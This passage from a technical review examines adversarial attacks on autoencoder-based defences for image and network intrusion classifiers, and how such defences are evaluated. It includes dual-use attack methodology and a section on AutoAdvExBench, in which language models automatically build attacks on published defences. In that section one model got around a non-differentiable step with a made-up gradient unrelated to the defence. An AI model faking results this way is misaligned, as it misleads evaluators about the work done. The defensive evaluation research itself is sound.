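Carlini and Wagner tested MagNet in the grey-box setting that Meng and Chen had proposed, without access to the defender's autoencoders. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own, separate from the 16 that the defender used. They then searched for one perturbation that would evade detection by all 32 and survive denoising by each of them.

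They summed the classification and detector terms over all 32 autoencoders and ran 10,000 steps of gradient descent. To leave a safety margin, they set their own detectors to flag 1% of clean images, whereas MagNet's flagged 0.1%. They also required the wrong label to win by a logit margin of 1. These are the results for 1,000 test images, each with a randomly chosen wrong label as the target:

| Dataset | Success against MagNet | Mean L2 distance, undefended | Mean L2 distance, MagNet |
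|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 1.64 | 2.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.30 | 0.45 |

MagNet forced the attacker to change images by 37% more on MNIST and 50% more on CIFAR-10, but almost all the attacks still succeeded. Carlini and Wagner did not tune the number of autoencoders or the margins, so a more careful attacker could probably succeed with smaller changes.

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, broke MagNet without using any knowledge of it. Their attack, EAD, minimises the Carlini-Wagner objective plus β times the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes to the pixels). After each step, it resets every pixel that has changed by β or less to its original value and shrinks the other changes by β. This leaves a small number of larger changes.

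They computed the perturbations from the undefended classifier and tried several confidence levels. These are the highest success rates:

| Attack and version of MagNet | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, standard MagNet | 10% | 52% |
| EAD, standard MagNet | 90.2% | 79.8% |
| EAD, wider autoencoders | 94.3% | 93.7% |
| EAD, two extra divergence detectors | 55.6% | – |
| EAD, both changes | 66.3% | – |

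Widening the autoencoders improved MagNet's results against the Carlini-Wagner attack but worsened its results against EAD. A defender who tuned the design only against Carlini-Wagner would therefore have chosen a system more vulnerable to EAD.

These success rates may overstate how often the attacks would beat the original MagNet, because Lu and colleagues could not reproduce its reported results and trained their own version. On CIFAR-10, the Carlini-Wagner attack beat their version 52% of the time, whereas Meng and Chen had reported accuracy above 80% at every confidence level. The large gap between the two attacks on the same MNIST system is more reliable than the exact rates.

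*On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* proposes repairing the defence with an added detector, which estimates how much information the classifier's outputs before and after rebuilding share. At one confidence level, this raised accuracy under EAD on MNIST by 32.3 percentage points. However, an attacker can choose the confidence level. At the worst level for each system, accuracy rose from 9.7% to 32.9% on MNIST and from 26.2% to 28.4% on CIFAR-10. In these tests, too, the attacker was unaware of the defence.

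### Defences that had already passed adaptive tests

By 2020, nearly all new defences came with some form of adaptive test. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Many of the original tests had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one.

Their attacks used only known techniques and were simpler than the ones they replaced. They advise testers to include every differentiable part of a defence, especially preprocessing, and to add extra loss terms only if a simpler attack fails. If a defence has many parts, one or two may account for most of its effect, and attacking those directly can be easier. For an autoencoder defence, the tester would first attack the denoiser and classifier together, then check how many of the resulting flows the detector flags before adding a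 detector term to the loss.

### Attacks along the learned surface of real traffic

The toy attack moves along the surface that the autoencoder has learned, often called the manifold. An attacker can search this surface directly by changing the autoencoder's compressed list of numbers and decoding the result. In the toy system, changing the list from (0.6, 0.3) to (0.5, 0.5) produces the flow (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has no reconstruction error.

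In *On and off the manifold*, Al-Fawa'reh, Abu-khalaf and colleagues (2025) built an attack of this type for industrial networks, using an autoencoder to perturb traffic in its compressed form. The attack reduced the detection rate of a neural intrusion detector from 99.72% to 41.5%, and that of a detector trained by reinforcement learning from 95.6% to 63.94%.

Their own defence, which is also based on an autoencoder, detected 94% of the attacks on the first system and 92% of those on the second. An autoencoder can therefore detect some on-manifold attacks made for another model. An attacker who knew about this defence would search along its surface instead. Detection rates for attacks on the other two systems are weak evidence of how well it would work against such an attacker.

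Longari, Cerracchio and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation*, used DeepFool to attack the detector itself. They studied six detectors for messages between a car's control units. Two are autoencoders, and the other four predict the next message and measure the prediction error. DeepFool normally works on a score that is 0 at the decision boundary, so they used the detector's error minus its threshold. The attack changed only the injected messages and rounded each signal to a valid value after every step.

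When the attacker had full access to the detector, DeepFool reduced recall, the share of malicious messages detected, by an average of 30.9 percentage points. Averaged over DeepFool and two versions of BIM, recall fell by 4.6 points for CANdito, the larger autoencoder, and by between 20.6 and 24.0 points for the other five detectors.

CANdito may have resisted the attacks partly because they didn't work properly. On the main dataset, the attacks usually changed its messages very little, with a mean largest change of 0.02 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. Rounding may have cancelled small steps, or the gradient may have been unhelpful. A label-only attack on CANdito would help settle this.

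The recall losses also overstate the damage to the car. In several attacks that gradually falsified one signal, the evasive messages ended up almost identical to the legitimate ones. The detector missed them, but they no longer did what the attacker wanted.

### Robust detection and robust classification

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) shows how to judge a detector's claims without attacking the detector. Tramèr calls a system robust on an input at distance ε if it labels the clean input correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every input within ε of it. He proves that anyone with such a system could build a classifier that never rejects and is robust at ε/2.

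The classifier handles an input in two steps:

1. If the original system accepts the input, use its label.
2. If the system rejects the input, search within ε/2 of it for an input that the system accepts, and use that label. If there is none, guess.

Suppose an attacker moves a clean flow x by at most ε/2, to x′, and the system rejects x′. The search will find an accepted input within ε/2 of x′, because x is one. Any input it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, and the system correctly labels every accepted input within that distance of x, so the classifier gives the right label.

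For example, a one-feature system might accept values from 0.1 to 0.3 as benign and from 0.7 to 0.9 as malicious, and reject everything else. For a clean benign flow at 0.2, it is robust at a distance of 0.48, because the malicious range starts 0.5 away. If an attacker moves the flow by 0.24, to 0.44, the system rejects it. A search within 0.24 of that point covers 0.20 to 0.68, where the only accepted values are labelled benign.

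The search could take impossibly long with a neural network, so the construction is not a practical defence. It is useful for checking whether a detector's claimed robustness is plausible, because it needs no extra training data, and data appears to limit robust classifiers more than computing power does. One CIFAR-10 detector's results implied 75% robust accuracy at an L2 distance of 2.9, and therefore a classifier with the same accuracy at 1.45. The best existing classifier reached 30% at that distance. Of the 14 published detectors that Tramèr examined, 12 implied classifiers far better than any that existed. Most of their designers had not tested them against adaptive attacks.

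The proof also works in reverse, from a robust classifier at ε/2 to a slow detector at ε. The best guaranteed results Tramèr found fit this relationship closely. On CIFAR-10, a classifier had guaranteed accuracy of 39% at 4 brightness levels, and a detector had 37% at 8 levels.

Tramèr estimates a detector's claimed robust accuracy by subtracting its false positive rate, its miss rate and the classifier's ordinary error rate from 100%. On NSL-KDD, MANDA has a 5% false positive rate, a 7.12% miss rate under FGSM and a 9.36% classifier error rate, which leaves about 78.5%. If that held for every attack that changes each feature by up to 5% of its range, it would imply that a classifier could reach 78.5% robust accuracy at half that budget, 2.5%. A tester could compare this figure with the accuracy of an adversarially trained classifier under a strong attack at the 2.5% budget. An accuracy far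 below 78.5% would suggest that MANDA's tests missed successful attacks.

A robustness claim can also be wrong because its perturbation budget is too large. One MNIST detector was reported to be robust at an L2 distance of 8.9, which is more than the average distance between an image and the nearest image of another digit. No system can be robust at that distance. For traffic, a tester can measure how far each malicious flow is from the nearest benign one before choosing a budget.

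### Secret autoencoders, query limits and limited knowledge

Defenders often argue that real attackers cannot do all this, for example because the autoencoders are kept secret or chosen at random. These two protections are the easiest to test, and Carlini and Wagner's attack on MagNet defeated both. The attack relied on knowing the classifier's parameters and MagNet's design. An attacker without training data similar to the defender's would find it harder to build useful copies of the autoencoders.

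Randomness can also create a weakness. Another image defence that Tramèr and colleagues broke combines an encoder with two decoders and draws random values for each decision. On some unaltered images, it gave a wrong label 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker who sends such an image 20 times has a 64% to 88% chance of getting at least one wrong label. More draws per decision would reduce these errors but slow the system down.

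*Query limits* protect against attackers who have to learn from the deployed system. They do nothing against the two attacks on MagNet, which ran on the attackers' own computers without querying the defender's system. Query limits are most useful when the attacker has neither the model nor similar data, and a defender who relies on query limits should also test attacks prepared on a surrogate.

*Limited knowledge* does make attacks weaker. Longari and colleagues repeated their DeepFool attack with surrogates and compared the average loss of recall:

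| What the attacker has | Loss of recall |
|---|---|
| The detector's parameters | 30.9 points |
| The detector's training data, but not its design | 10.4 points |
| Other data from the same dataset | 10.4 points |

Knowing the parameters helped the attacker far more than knowing the training data. In some cases, perturbations computed on a surrogate even made the attack easier to detect.

The 10.4 points in the last row may be too high. In one of the five simulated attacks on the main dataset, using surrogates with the same design as the target did about as much damage as using the target directly. This did not happen in the other four, and it could mean that the surrogate and target were accidentally the same model. The surrogate's data also came from the same car as the target's, whereas a real attacker might have only a similar car.

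In a car, the attacker may also be unable to compute a perturbation quickly enough as messages arrive. Longari and colleagues tried preparing sequences in advance and injecting them later. This often worked for two of the twelve message types, whose signals change slowly. For the other ten, it worked reliably only when the preceding traffic was almost identical to the traffic the attacker had prepared for.

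These results support reporting a limited-knowledge test in addition to the white-box test, not instead of it. Tramèr and colleagues warn that even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so such attacks cannot disprove a claim of 50% robust accuracy. Attackers also need less knowledge to beat some defences than others. EAD, for example, beat MagNet without using any information about it. Carlini and Wagner recommend that anyone who claims security against an attacker with limited knowledge should at least make the adversarial examples on a copy of the defence, not on the undefended classifier.

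### Automating adaptive attacks

Skill also limits real attackers. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own attack. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can develop such attacks. It contains 51 implementations of image defences from published research and 24 simplified versions written as teaching exercises. A model receives the defence's code and 1,000 images, and succeeds if it cuts accuracy to below half its original level.

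The models worked in four stages: running the defence, making it differentiable, trying FGSM, and extending FGSM to an iterative attack. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercises and 13% of the research implementations, although a figure caption gives the latter as 17%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the research implementations.

Many of the models' failures to break a defence had little to do with how robust it was. Of the 51 research implementations, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 running in a usable form and made 22 of them differentiable. FGSM then worked on 13 and the iterative attack on 11. None of the models broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of TensorFlow. In one case, a model got around a non-differentiable step by using a made-up gradient unrelated to the defence.

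An attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost about $0.51 per defence. Much stronger models have appeared since these tests, so the success rates are a lower bound on what an attacker could automate now.

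## Computing accuracy under attack

After attacking a defended system, the tester knows which flows the detector flagged, how the classifier labelled the rest, and which flagged flows the denoiser could restore. Papers calculate accuracy from these outcomes in different ways, so the same test can give 88%, 67% or 60%.

### Formulas for rejecting and cleaning

The detector flags f of N clean flows. Another c flows pass and get the right label, and r of the flagged flows would get the right label after denoising. N′, f′, c′ and r′ are the same counts for adversarial flows. In this example, flows that pass go straight to the classifier. If a system denoises them first, as MagNet does, c is the number of passing flows that get the right label after denoising.

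Suppose the classifier alone labels 940 of 1,000 clean flows correctly. The detector flags 50 of these flows, and the classifier labels 900 of the other 950 correctly. After denoising, it would label 30 of the 50 flagged flows correctly. Of 1,000 adversarial flows, the detector flags 700, and the classifier labels 180 of the other 300 correctly. After denoising, it would label 490 of the 700 flagged flows correctly.

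| Quantity | System that rejects flagged flows | System that cleans flagged flows |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | c/N = 90% | (c + r)/N = 93% |
| False positive rate | f/N = 5% | f/N = 5% |
| Detection rate | f′/N′ = 70% | f′/N′ = 70% |
| Label recovery | – | r′/f′ = 70% |
| Accuracy under attack | (f′ + c′)/N′ = 88% | (c′ + r′)/N′ = 67% |
| Attack success rate | (N′ − f′ − c′)/N′ = 12% | (N′ − c′ − r′)/N′ = 33% |

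Accuracy on clean traffic is 94% without the defence, so the defence lowers clean accuracy by four percentage points if it rejects flagged flows and by one if it cleans them.

The attack success rate here counts any wrong label as a success. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026) counts only malicious flows that the system labels normal.

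All these figures have to come from the same detector threshold. *Enhancing Robustness Against Adversarial Examples in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* reports that its packet-based detector caught 34.77% of unaltered attacks when the allowed false positive rate was 1%, and 62.07% of disguised attacks when it was 10%. The second figure is higher because the test allowed more false positives, not because disguise made attacks easier to catch.

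Robust accuracy takes the worst outcome for each flow:

R = (1/N) Σᵢ min ok(x′), over every x′ within ε of xᵢ

Here ok(x′) is 1 if the system handles x′ correctly and 0 otherwise. A cleaning system handles x′ correctly if it gives the right final label. A rejecting system can either give the right label or flag x′, unless x′ is the unaltered flow, which must pass and get the right label. Any value measured with attacks is an upper limit on R.

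### 88%, 67% or 60%

Counting every flag as a success gives (700 + 180)/1,000 = 88%, which is how often the attacker fails to get a wrong label accepted. Meng and Chen scored MagNet this way. This measure suits an operator who can block a suspicious flow or hold it for inspection. *Playing it Safe* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) argues that in many safety-critical uses, giving no answer is less harmful than giving a wrong one.

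If the system cleans flagged flows, counting only correct labels gives an accuracy of (490 + 180)/1,000 = 67% on adversarial flows. This figure matters to an operator who has to label every flow, for example to give calls priority. If the system rejects flagged flows instead, 18% of adversarial flows get the right label, 12% get a wrong one and 70% get none. Accuracy and error then no longer add up to 100%, as *GAT* (2019) points out for classifiers that can reject inputs.

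Counting only the adversarial flows that passed the detector gives 180/300 = 60%. This tells an operator how often the classifier's label is correct for an adversarial flow that the detector missed. The figure does not depend on how many flows the detector missed. If only 10 had passed and the classifier had labelled 6 correctly, it would still be 60%.

### The cost of a rejection

A detector that flags everything would score 100% by the first count, but not under Tramèr's definition of robustness, which also requires the system to label the clean original correctly. If the system flagged or mislabelled the clean originals of 40 of the 880 successes, the score would drop to 84%.

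Even so, a system can score well while rejecting flows that have barely changed. In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) tested the image classifier CCAT on handwritten digits. It rejected only 1.82% of clean images, and its robust accuracy was 75.50% at an L-infinity budget of 0.4 when rejections counted as successes. But for 99.30% of the test images, it rejected some version that differed from the original by no more than 0.02. A traffic classifier with this flaw might reject flows after ordinary congestion.

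They propose plotting a curve that shows, for each α between 0 and 1, the share of inputs for which the system correctly labels every version changed by up to αε, and either rejects or correctly labels every version changed by up to ε. At α = 0 this is Tramèr's measure, and at α = 1 every rejection counts as an error. CCAT's curve starts at 75.50% and falls to 0.70% or less by α = 0.05.

An operator can also use the curve to assign a penalty to rejections. If the penalty falls linearly from 1 for a clean flow to 0 for a flow at the full budget, the expected loss is 1 minus the average height of the curve.

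### Several attacks on the same flows

Suppose a defence correctly handles 90%, 85%, 95% and 92% of the same flows under four attacks. The mean is 90.5%, but an attacker can try all four and use whichever works. The share of flows handled correctly under all four attacks is at most 85%, which happens if every flow that fails under any attack also fails under the second. It is at least 62%, which happens if no flow fails under more than one attack, since the failure rates of 10%, 15%, 5% and 8% add up to 38%. Calculating the exact share requires the results for each flow under every attack.

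Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend taking the worst result across attacks for each input, then averaging over inputs. They add that the single strongest attack often gives nearly the same accuracy. AutoAttack, a widely used set of four attacks on image classifiers, counts an input as broken if any of the four succeeds. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers reported in all but one of 49 cases, and lower by more than 10 percentage points in 13 of them. Both the stronger attacks and the stricter counting contributed to these reductions.

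The mean can conceal a weakness to one attack. Alatawi reports an average attack success rate of 0.03 for a defended intrusion detector under eight attacks. The rate was 0.27 under ZOO and zero under the other seven. Alatawi also combines three measures into a Robustness Index:

RI = (balanced accuracy + macro F1 − attack success rate + 1)/3

With the first two at 0.98, raising the attack success rate from 0.03 to 0.27 lowers the index only from 0.98 to 0.90.

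Accuracy under attack is an average over flows, even when each flow is scored by its worst result. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) criticises standard evaluations for this averaging and proposes adding or altering training samples to find the conditions in which a defence is weakest.

### Which flows the tester attacks

Some papers report attacks on every test input, and others only on inputs that the classifier labels correctly before the attack. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 flows correctly, and an attack makes it mislabel 180 of those 900. Accuracy under attack is 720 out of 1,000, or 72%. Subtracting the attack success rate of 20% (180 out of 900) from 100% would wrongly give 80%.

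Other papers keep only the adversarial flows that fooled the bare classifier. In the main example, this would remove the 180 flows that passed with the right label, because they had not fooled it. If all 700 flagged flows had fooled it, 820 flows would remain, and the scores would fall from 88% to 85%, from 67% to 60%, and from 60% to 0%.

Accuracy under attack also depends on whether the tester alters benign flows. Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, perturbed the whole test set, whereas Alatawi perturbed only malicious flows. An intruder usually gains little by altering benign flows.

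### Rare classes and low baselines

If 98% of flows are benign, a classifier that labels everything benign has 98% accuracy and detects no attacks. Testers should therefore report recall and precision for each class, treating that class as the positive class. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Balanced accuracy is recall averaged over all classes, and it is 50% here. Macro F1 averages F1 in the same way. Weighted F1 counts each class in proportion to its size, so rare classes again hardly affect the score.

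One of the neural networks that Raj and colleagues tested had a weighted F1 of 0.992 on clean traffic. Its F1 was 0.343 for UDP floods, which had 142 test flows, and 0.041 for ARP spoofing, which had one. The macro F1 over all 12 classes comes to 0.857. The F1 of 0.041 implies that the network caught the one spoofing flow and mislabelled 47 other flows as ARP spoofing.

Accuracy under attack can mislead in the same way. In their tests, FGSM with a budget of 0.01 cut a random forest's accuracy from 99.98% to 26.8% and left its weighted F1 at 0.116. A model that labelled every flow benign would have scored almost the same, 26.9% and 0.114, so the forest may have been detecting almost no attacks.

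Ratios can also mislead when the baseline is low. *Enhancing Robustness Against Adversarial Examples in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* describes its detector as 79 times better than an earlier one on unaltered attacks, because it caught 34.77% of them and the earlier one caught 0.44%. Flagging 1% of traffic at random would have caught more attacks than the earlier detector, and the new one still missed about two thirds of them. Reporting both rates, with the difference in percentage points, avoids this problem.

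### Confidence intervals and comparisons

A score based on a sample of flows has a margin of error. The usual formula, p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n), gives intervals that are too narrow, according to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026). The Wilson interval is more accurate. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) gives a formula equivalent to this one, where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

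[p + z²/(2n) ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

In the main example, the intervals are 85.8% to 89.9% for the 88% score, 64.0% to 69.8% for the 67% score, and 54.4% to 65.4% for the 60% score, which is based on only 300 flows. If a detector catches 100 out of 100 adversarial flows, the usual formula gives a margin of zero, while the Wilson interval runs from 96.3% to 100%.

Both formulas assume that flows are independent, but one port scan can produce hundreds of nearly identical flows. If the 1,000 flows came from 20 scans and all flows from a scan had the same outcome, the effective sample size would be 20, and the interval for 88% would widen to roughly 67% to 96%. A tester can resample whole scans with replacement many times, recompute the score each time, and see how much it varies. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) recommends this method, called the bootstrap,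 for F1 too.

*Jev-IDS* (2026) compares two defences on the same flows with McNemar's test, which is based only on the flows where one defence is correct and the other is not. Suppose one defence handles 880 of 1,000 flows correctly and another handles 860. If their results differ on only 20 flows, the first is correct on all 20, which is strong evidence that it is better on this kind of traffic. If they differ on 220, the first is correct on 120 and the second on 100. Two equally good defences would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five.

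These methods measure only the uncertainty from the choice of flows. A stronger attack could push the accuracy far below the interval.

### Added latency

A defence that cleans only flagged flows has a mean delay of:

detector time + share flagged × denoiser time

If the detector takes 0.1 milliseconds and the denoiser takes 5, the mean delay per flow is 0.35 milliseconds when 5% of flows are flagged and 3.6 when 70% are. An attacker can therefore slow the system down by sending flows that the detector flags. Testers should measure delay both on clean traffic and under attack, and report the delay for the slowest 1% of flows as well as the mean.

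The detector in *Enhancing Robustness Against Adversarial Examples in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* checks 100 randomly masked copies of each flow and still processes 17,550 flows a second on one graphics processor. This throughput works out to an average of 57 microseconds per flow, but a single flow may wait longer if the processor handles many at once. *Passive Hybrid Network-Based Intrusion Detection System (Hybrid-NIDS) Combining Suricata and Random Forest* (2026) acknowledges that timing the model alone leaves out feature extraction and the rest of the path from flow to alert.

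### A reporting checklist

Carlini and colleagues published a checklist in 2019, with a warning that an ineffective defence could pass every item. This shorter list adapts it to detectors and denoisers and adds some newer advice:

1. State the attacker's goal, knowledge and budget, including the norm, the feature scaling and which features can change.
2. Report clean accuracy with and without the defence, and show how it changes with the detector's threshold.
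3. Give the raw counts of flagged, passed and restored flows, and say which flows the attack started from.
4. Attack the full system with adaptive attacks, including one that needs only labels, and list every setting.
5. Plot accuracy against the budget until the attack always succeeds, and count a flow as broken if any attack breaks it.
6. Show that doubling the number of steps does not strengthen the attack. Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, offer six automatic checks for attacks that fail for technical reasons, along with fixes.
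7. Say so if an attack cannot run on the system. *A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) warns against counting this as evidence of robustness.
8. Report recall for each class, confidence intervals and added latency.
9. Release the code and the trained models, so that others can try stronger attacks.

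## Judging published results

Headline scores for autoencoder defences on network data reach 95%, 99% and even 100%, but the tests behind them differ too much for the scores to rank the systems. Seven questions help to show what each score means:

1. What data did the researchers use, and how did they turn records into inputs?
2. Which classifier does the defence protect, and how accurate was it beforehand?
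3. Which attacks did they run, and with what budgets?
4. Did they also train the defence on those attacks?
5. What did the attacker know about the defence?
6. Could the altered flows exist as packets?
7. What counted as a success: a flag, a correct label or a small reconstruction error?

### ROLDEF

Gungor, Rosing and Aksanli (2024), in *ROLDEF*, built a detector and denoiser for industrial networks. Their dataset, X-IIoTID, covers 18 kinds of attack and combines network traffic with device logs, alerts and resource readings. They protected six classifiers in turn, from a decision tree to a neural network. The defence works on windows of records, with 20 windows in the test data:

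1. An autoencoder rebuilds every record in the window, and the detector averages the absolute differences between input and output.
2. If the average is 0.01 or less, the records go to the classifier unchanged.
3. If it is higher, four denoising autoencoders each clean the window, and the system keeps the version on which the classifier performs best.

Each of the four autoencoders was trained on a different attack: FGSM, RFGSM (FGSM with a random start), PGD or MIM (a form of BIM that carries part of each step's direction into the next). Half of the training inputs were clean, and half were adversarial with a budget of 0.5. The tests used the same four attacks, with budgets drawn at random from 0.1 to 0.9.

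Gungor and colleagues computed all the perturbations on a surrogate neural network trained on the target's own training data, without taking the defence into account. They therefore tested the denoisers on the same attacks, from the same source, that the denoisers had been trained to remove.

A more basic problem with step 3 is that it needs the true labels. Gungor and colleagues choose the autoencoder by the classifier's accuracy or F1 score on the window under test. An operator doesn't have true labels for live traffic, so the system as tested cannot run on a real network. Choosing on the same window used for testing also inflates the score. If the four autoencoders were equally good and their accuracies on a window varied independently with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the best of the four would average about 3 points above any one of them. Choosing one autoencoder in advance,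 on separate labelled data, would remove both problems.

The windows also made detection easy, because each was either entirely clean or entirely adversarial. If clean records have an average difference of 0.005 and adversarial ones 0.05, a window with 10% adversarial records averages 0.0095. That is under the threshold of 0.01, so the whole window reaches the classifier without denoising. The smallest budget tested, 0.1, is also ten times the threshold. Gungor and colleagues report accuracy and F1 but not the detector's miss and false positive rates.

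The best-known result is an accuracy gain of up to 965.1% relative to no defence. With every window under attack, the defended neural network had 65.1% accuracy, so its undefended accuracy must have been about 6%, a gain of 59 percentage points.

That one network also accounts for much of the average improvement. Gungor and colleagues report that ROLDEF raised F1 by an average of 114% over no defence and 50.1% over adversarial training. For the other five classifiers, the averages are about 49% and 12%. The surrogate was also a neural network, which probably explains why the attacks did so much damage to this target.

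These are the neural network's accuracies with three defences:

| Share of windows attacked | Adversarial training | Defensive distillation | ROLDEF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 73.3% | 26.8% | 65.1% |
| 50% | 66.6% | 60.6% | 81.6% |
| 25% | 68.7% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| 0% | 68.1% | 96.8% | 97.2% |

Gungor and colleagues conclude that ROLDEF performs best at every attack ratio, but adversarial training had higher accuracy when every window was under attack. ROLDEF's advantage at the other ratios comes largely from clean traffic, on which adversarial training had only 68.1% accuracy. That makes it a weak baseline, and better-tuned adversarial training might have narrowed the gap. ROLDEF's F1 under full attack was only 30.7%, which suggests that it still mislabelled many of the rarer classes.

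ROLDEF took 0.09 milliseconds longer per record than adversarial training. This figure excludes the wait for a window to fill and includes a selection step that an operator could not carry out.

### Mutated traffic

Traffic mutation disguises traffic without taking the classifier into account. It changes packet sizes and the gaps between packets by a fixed rule, such as padding every packet to the maximum size or sending packets at constant intervals. *Denoising Adversarial Autoencoder for Obfuscated Traffic Detection and Recovery* (2020) combines a denoising autoencoder with a discriminator, a network that learns to tell mutated flows from denoised ones, and reports a detection rate of 83.7%. A later paper, *Mutated traffic detection and recovery* (2022), reports an average of up to 95%.

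The 2020 system turns the first 16 packets of a flow into a 4 × 4 colour image, with packet size, time gap and direction as the three colour channels. Its designers used the same ten mutation rules in training and testing. The results therefore measure how well the system recognises kinds of mutation it saw in training, and could be quite different against an attacker who searched for changes that fool the classifier.

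Denoising restored some of the classifier's accuracy on normal device traffic after uniform changes, such as padding to the maximum size. It did not recover the original flow after several of the random changes. The designers acknowledge that an operator would need to know the mutation rule in advance to decide whether to classify a flow before or after denoising.

The 95% figure covers detection only. For recovery, the two papers report a reconstruction error below 0.1 and a loss below 0.3. If these are mean squared errors on values between 0 and 1, an error of 0.1 means a typical value is off by about 0.32. Under the same assumption, a denoiser that outputs 0.5 for every value has an error of at most 0.25, so a loss below 0.3 is not by itself evidence of recovery. The share of flows classified correctly after denoising would be a much better measure.

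### How much the autoencoder contributes

When a defence combines several methods, the autoencoder may contribute little to its total score. Saadouni and colleagues' smart-agriculture system is a good example because they also tested its parts separately. VGG16, a network trained on ordinary photographs, extracts features from each image built from 138 records, and a random forest assigns the image one of eight labels. Each image gets only one label, but consecutive records on a live network may mix benign and malicious traffic.

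The denoiser trained only on clean images, while the random forest trained on adversarial ones as well. Saadouni and colleagues computed the attacks on VGG16 without the denoiser. These are the accuracies at a budget of 0.3, where FGM is the L2 version of FGSM:

| Defence | FGM | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.28% | 17.55% | 50.69% |
| Denoiser only | 50.46% | 48.69% | 99.54% |
| Adversarial training only | 95.64% | 97.38% | 97.01% |
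| Both | 96.50% | 99.56% | 99.62% |

Adversarial training accounts for most of the defence's success at this budget, and the denoiser adds 0.9 to 2.6 percentage points. On its own, the denoiser left accuracy near 50% under two of the attacks and recovered none of the reconnaissance traffic. At a budget of 0.1, it kept accuracy at or above 98.35% under all three attacks. That result is more informative than the combined score because the denoiser was not trained on those attacks.

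The PGD results fail two basic checks. PGD did far less damage than FGSM, and undefended accuracy under PGD rose from 47.00% to 50.69% when the budget grew from 0.1 to 0.3. The denoiser's 99.54% therefore probably reflects a badly configured attack.

The abstract also gives a minimum accuracy of 96.71% at a budget of 0.3. This figure comes from a separate test that mixed traffic images with photographs of crops, and the system labelled all the crop photographs correctly. The minimum for traffic alone is 96.50%.

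Soltani, Nejadshamsi and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, use an autoencoder to recheck flows. Seven classifiers vote through an eighth model, and any flow they label benign goes to an autoencoder that learned from benign traffic. If its reconstruction error is above the 95th percentile of validation errors, the system relabels the flow malicious. Nothing in the system denoises. These are its detection rates with and without the autoencoder:

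| Dataset and training | Classifiers only | With autoencoder | Share of missed attacks recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD, ordinary | 72.42% | 77.80% | 20% |
| NSL-KDD, adversarial | 90.29% | 92.99% | 28% |
| UNSW-NB15, ordinary | 86.05% | 86.23% | 1.3% |
| UNSW-NB15, adversarial | 99.78% | 99.97% | 86% |

The last column follows from the other two. On UNSW-NB15 with ordinary training, the classifiers missed 13.95% of attacks. The autoencoder caught 0.18 percentage points of these, or about 1.3% of the missed attacks. That is lower than the rate at which it should flag benign traffic, since a threshold at the 95th percentile should flag about 5% of benign flows if the validation flows were benign. With adversarial training, the autoencoder caught most of the missed attacks, but the classifiers had missed only 0.22% of attacks.

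The 99.97% detection rate also leaves out false alarms, which were probably common. Soltani and colleagues report 77.71% accuracy on unmodified UNSW-NB15 traffic. If both figures describe the same system and test, missed attacks account for at most 0.03 of the 22.29 percentage points of error. Nearly all the errors would then be benign flows labelled malicious, and the false positive rate would be at least 22%.

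They tested with FGSM and with a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce malicious flows that look benign. They computed the FGSM examples on a separate neural network and did not report the value of ε. They also tested a model trained on examples from one method against examples from the other, which is a harder test than repeating the training attack.

However, the attacks seem weak. On UNSW-NB15, the system's F1 was 73.62% on unmodified traffic, 79.84% on flows from the generative network and 78.14% under FGSM. An attack that raises F1 has either failed or been tested on a different mix of flows. A plain nearest-neighbour classifier, without adversarial training or an autoencoder, had an F1 of at least 81% in all three conditions.

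Researchers have also tried autoencoders as detectors and denoisers on photographs of road signs, with more modest results. The denoiser restored at most about 10 percentage points of accuracy under FGSM and 30 under PGD. A detector that used the classifier's internal features caught every adversarial image at a budget of 0.1, but its false positive rate was about 70%.

### RePO and SPRITZ-1.5C under direct attack

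*Enhancing Robustness Against Adversarial Examples in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* tests its detector, RePO, against an attacker who has a copy of it and knows all its parameters. RePO hides a random 75% of each input and uses a denoising autoencoder to reconstruct the whole input. Because the autoencoder has learned only from benign traffic, it should fill the gaps in malicious traffic badly. The stronger version, RePO+, repeats this with 100 random masks, divides the scores into five groups and adds up the lowest score from each. This discards scores that are high only because a mask hid something essential.

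The attacker went through each attack one packet at a time. When a packet scored above the threshold, the attacker tried delaying it, splitting it or inserting a fake packet that the victim would ignore. At a 10% false positive rate, the average detection rate of the packet version of RePO+ over 11 attack types fell by 2.36 percentage points, to 62.07%. For Kitsune, an earlier detector, it fell by 26.74 points, to 16.62%. The flow version of RePO+ had a detection rate of 47.02% under attack, compared with about 35% for each of two earlier detectors.

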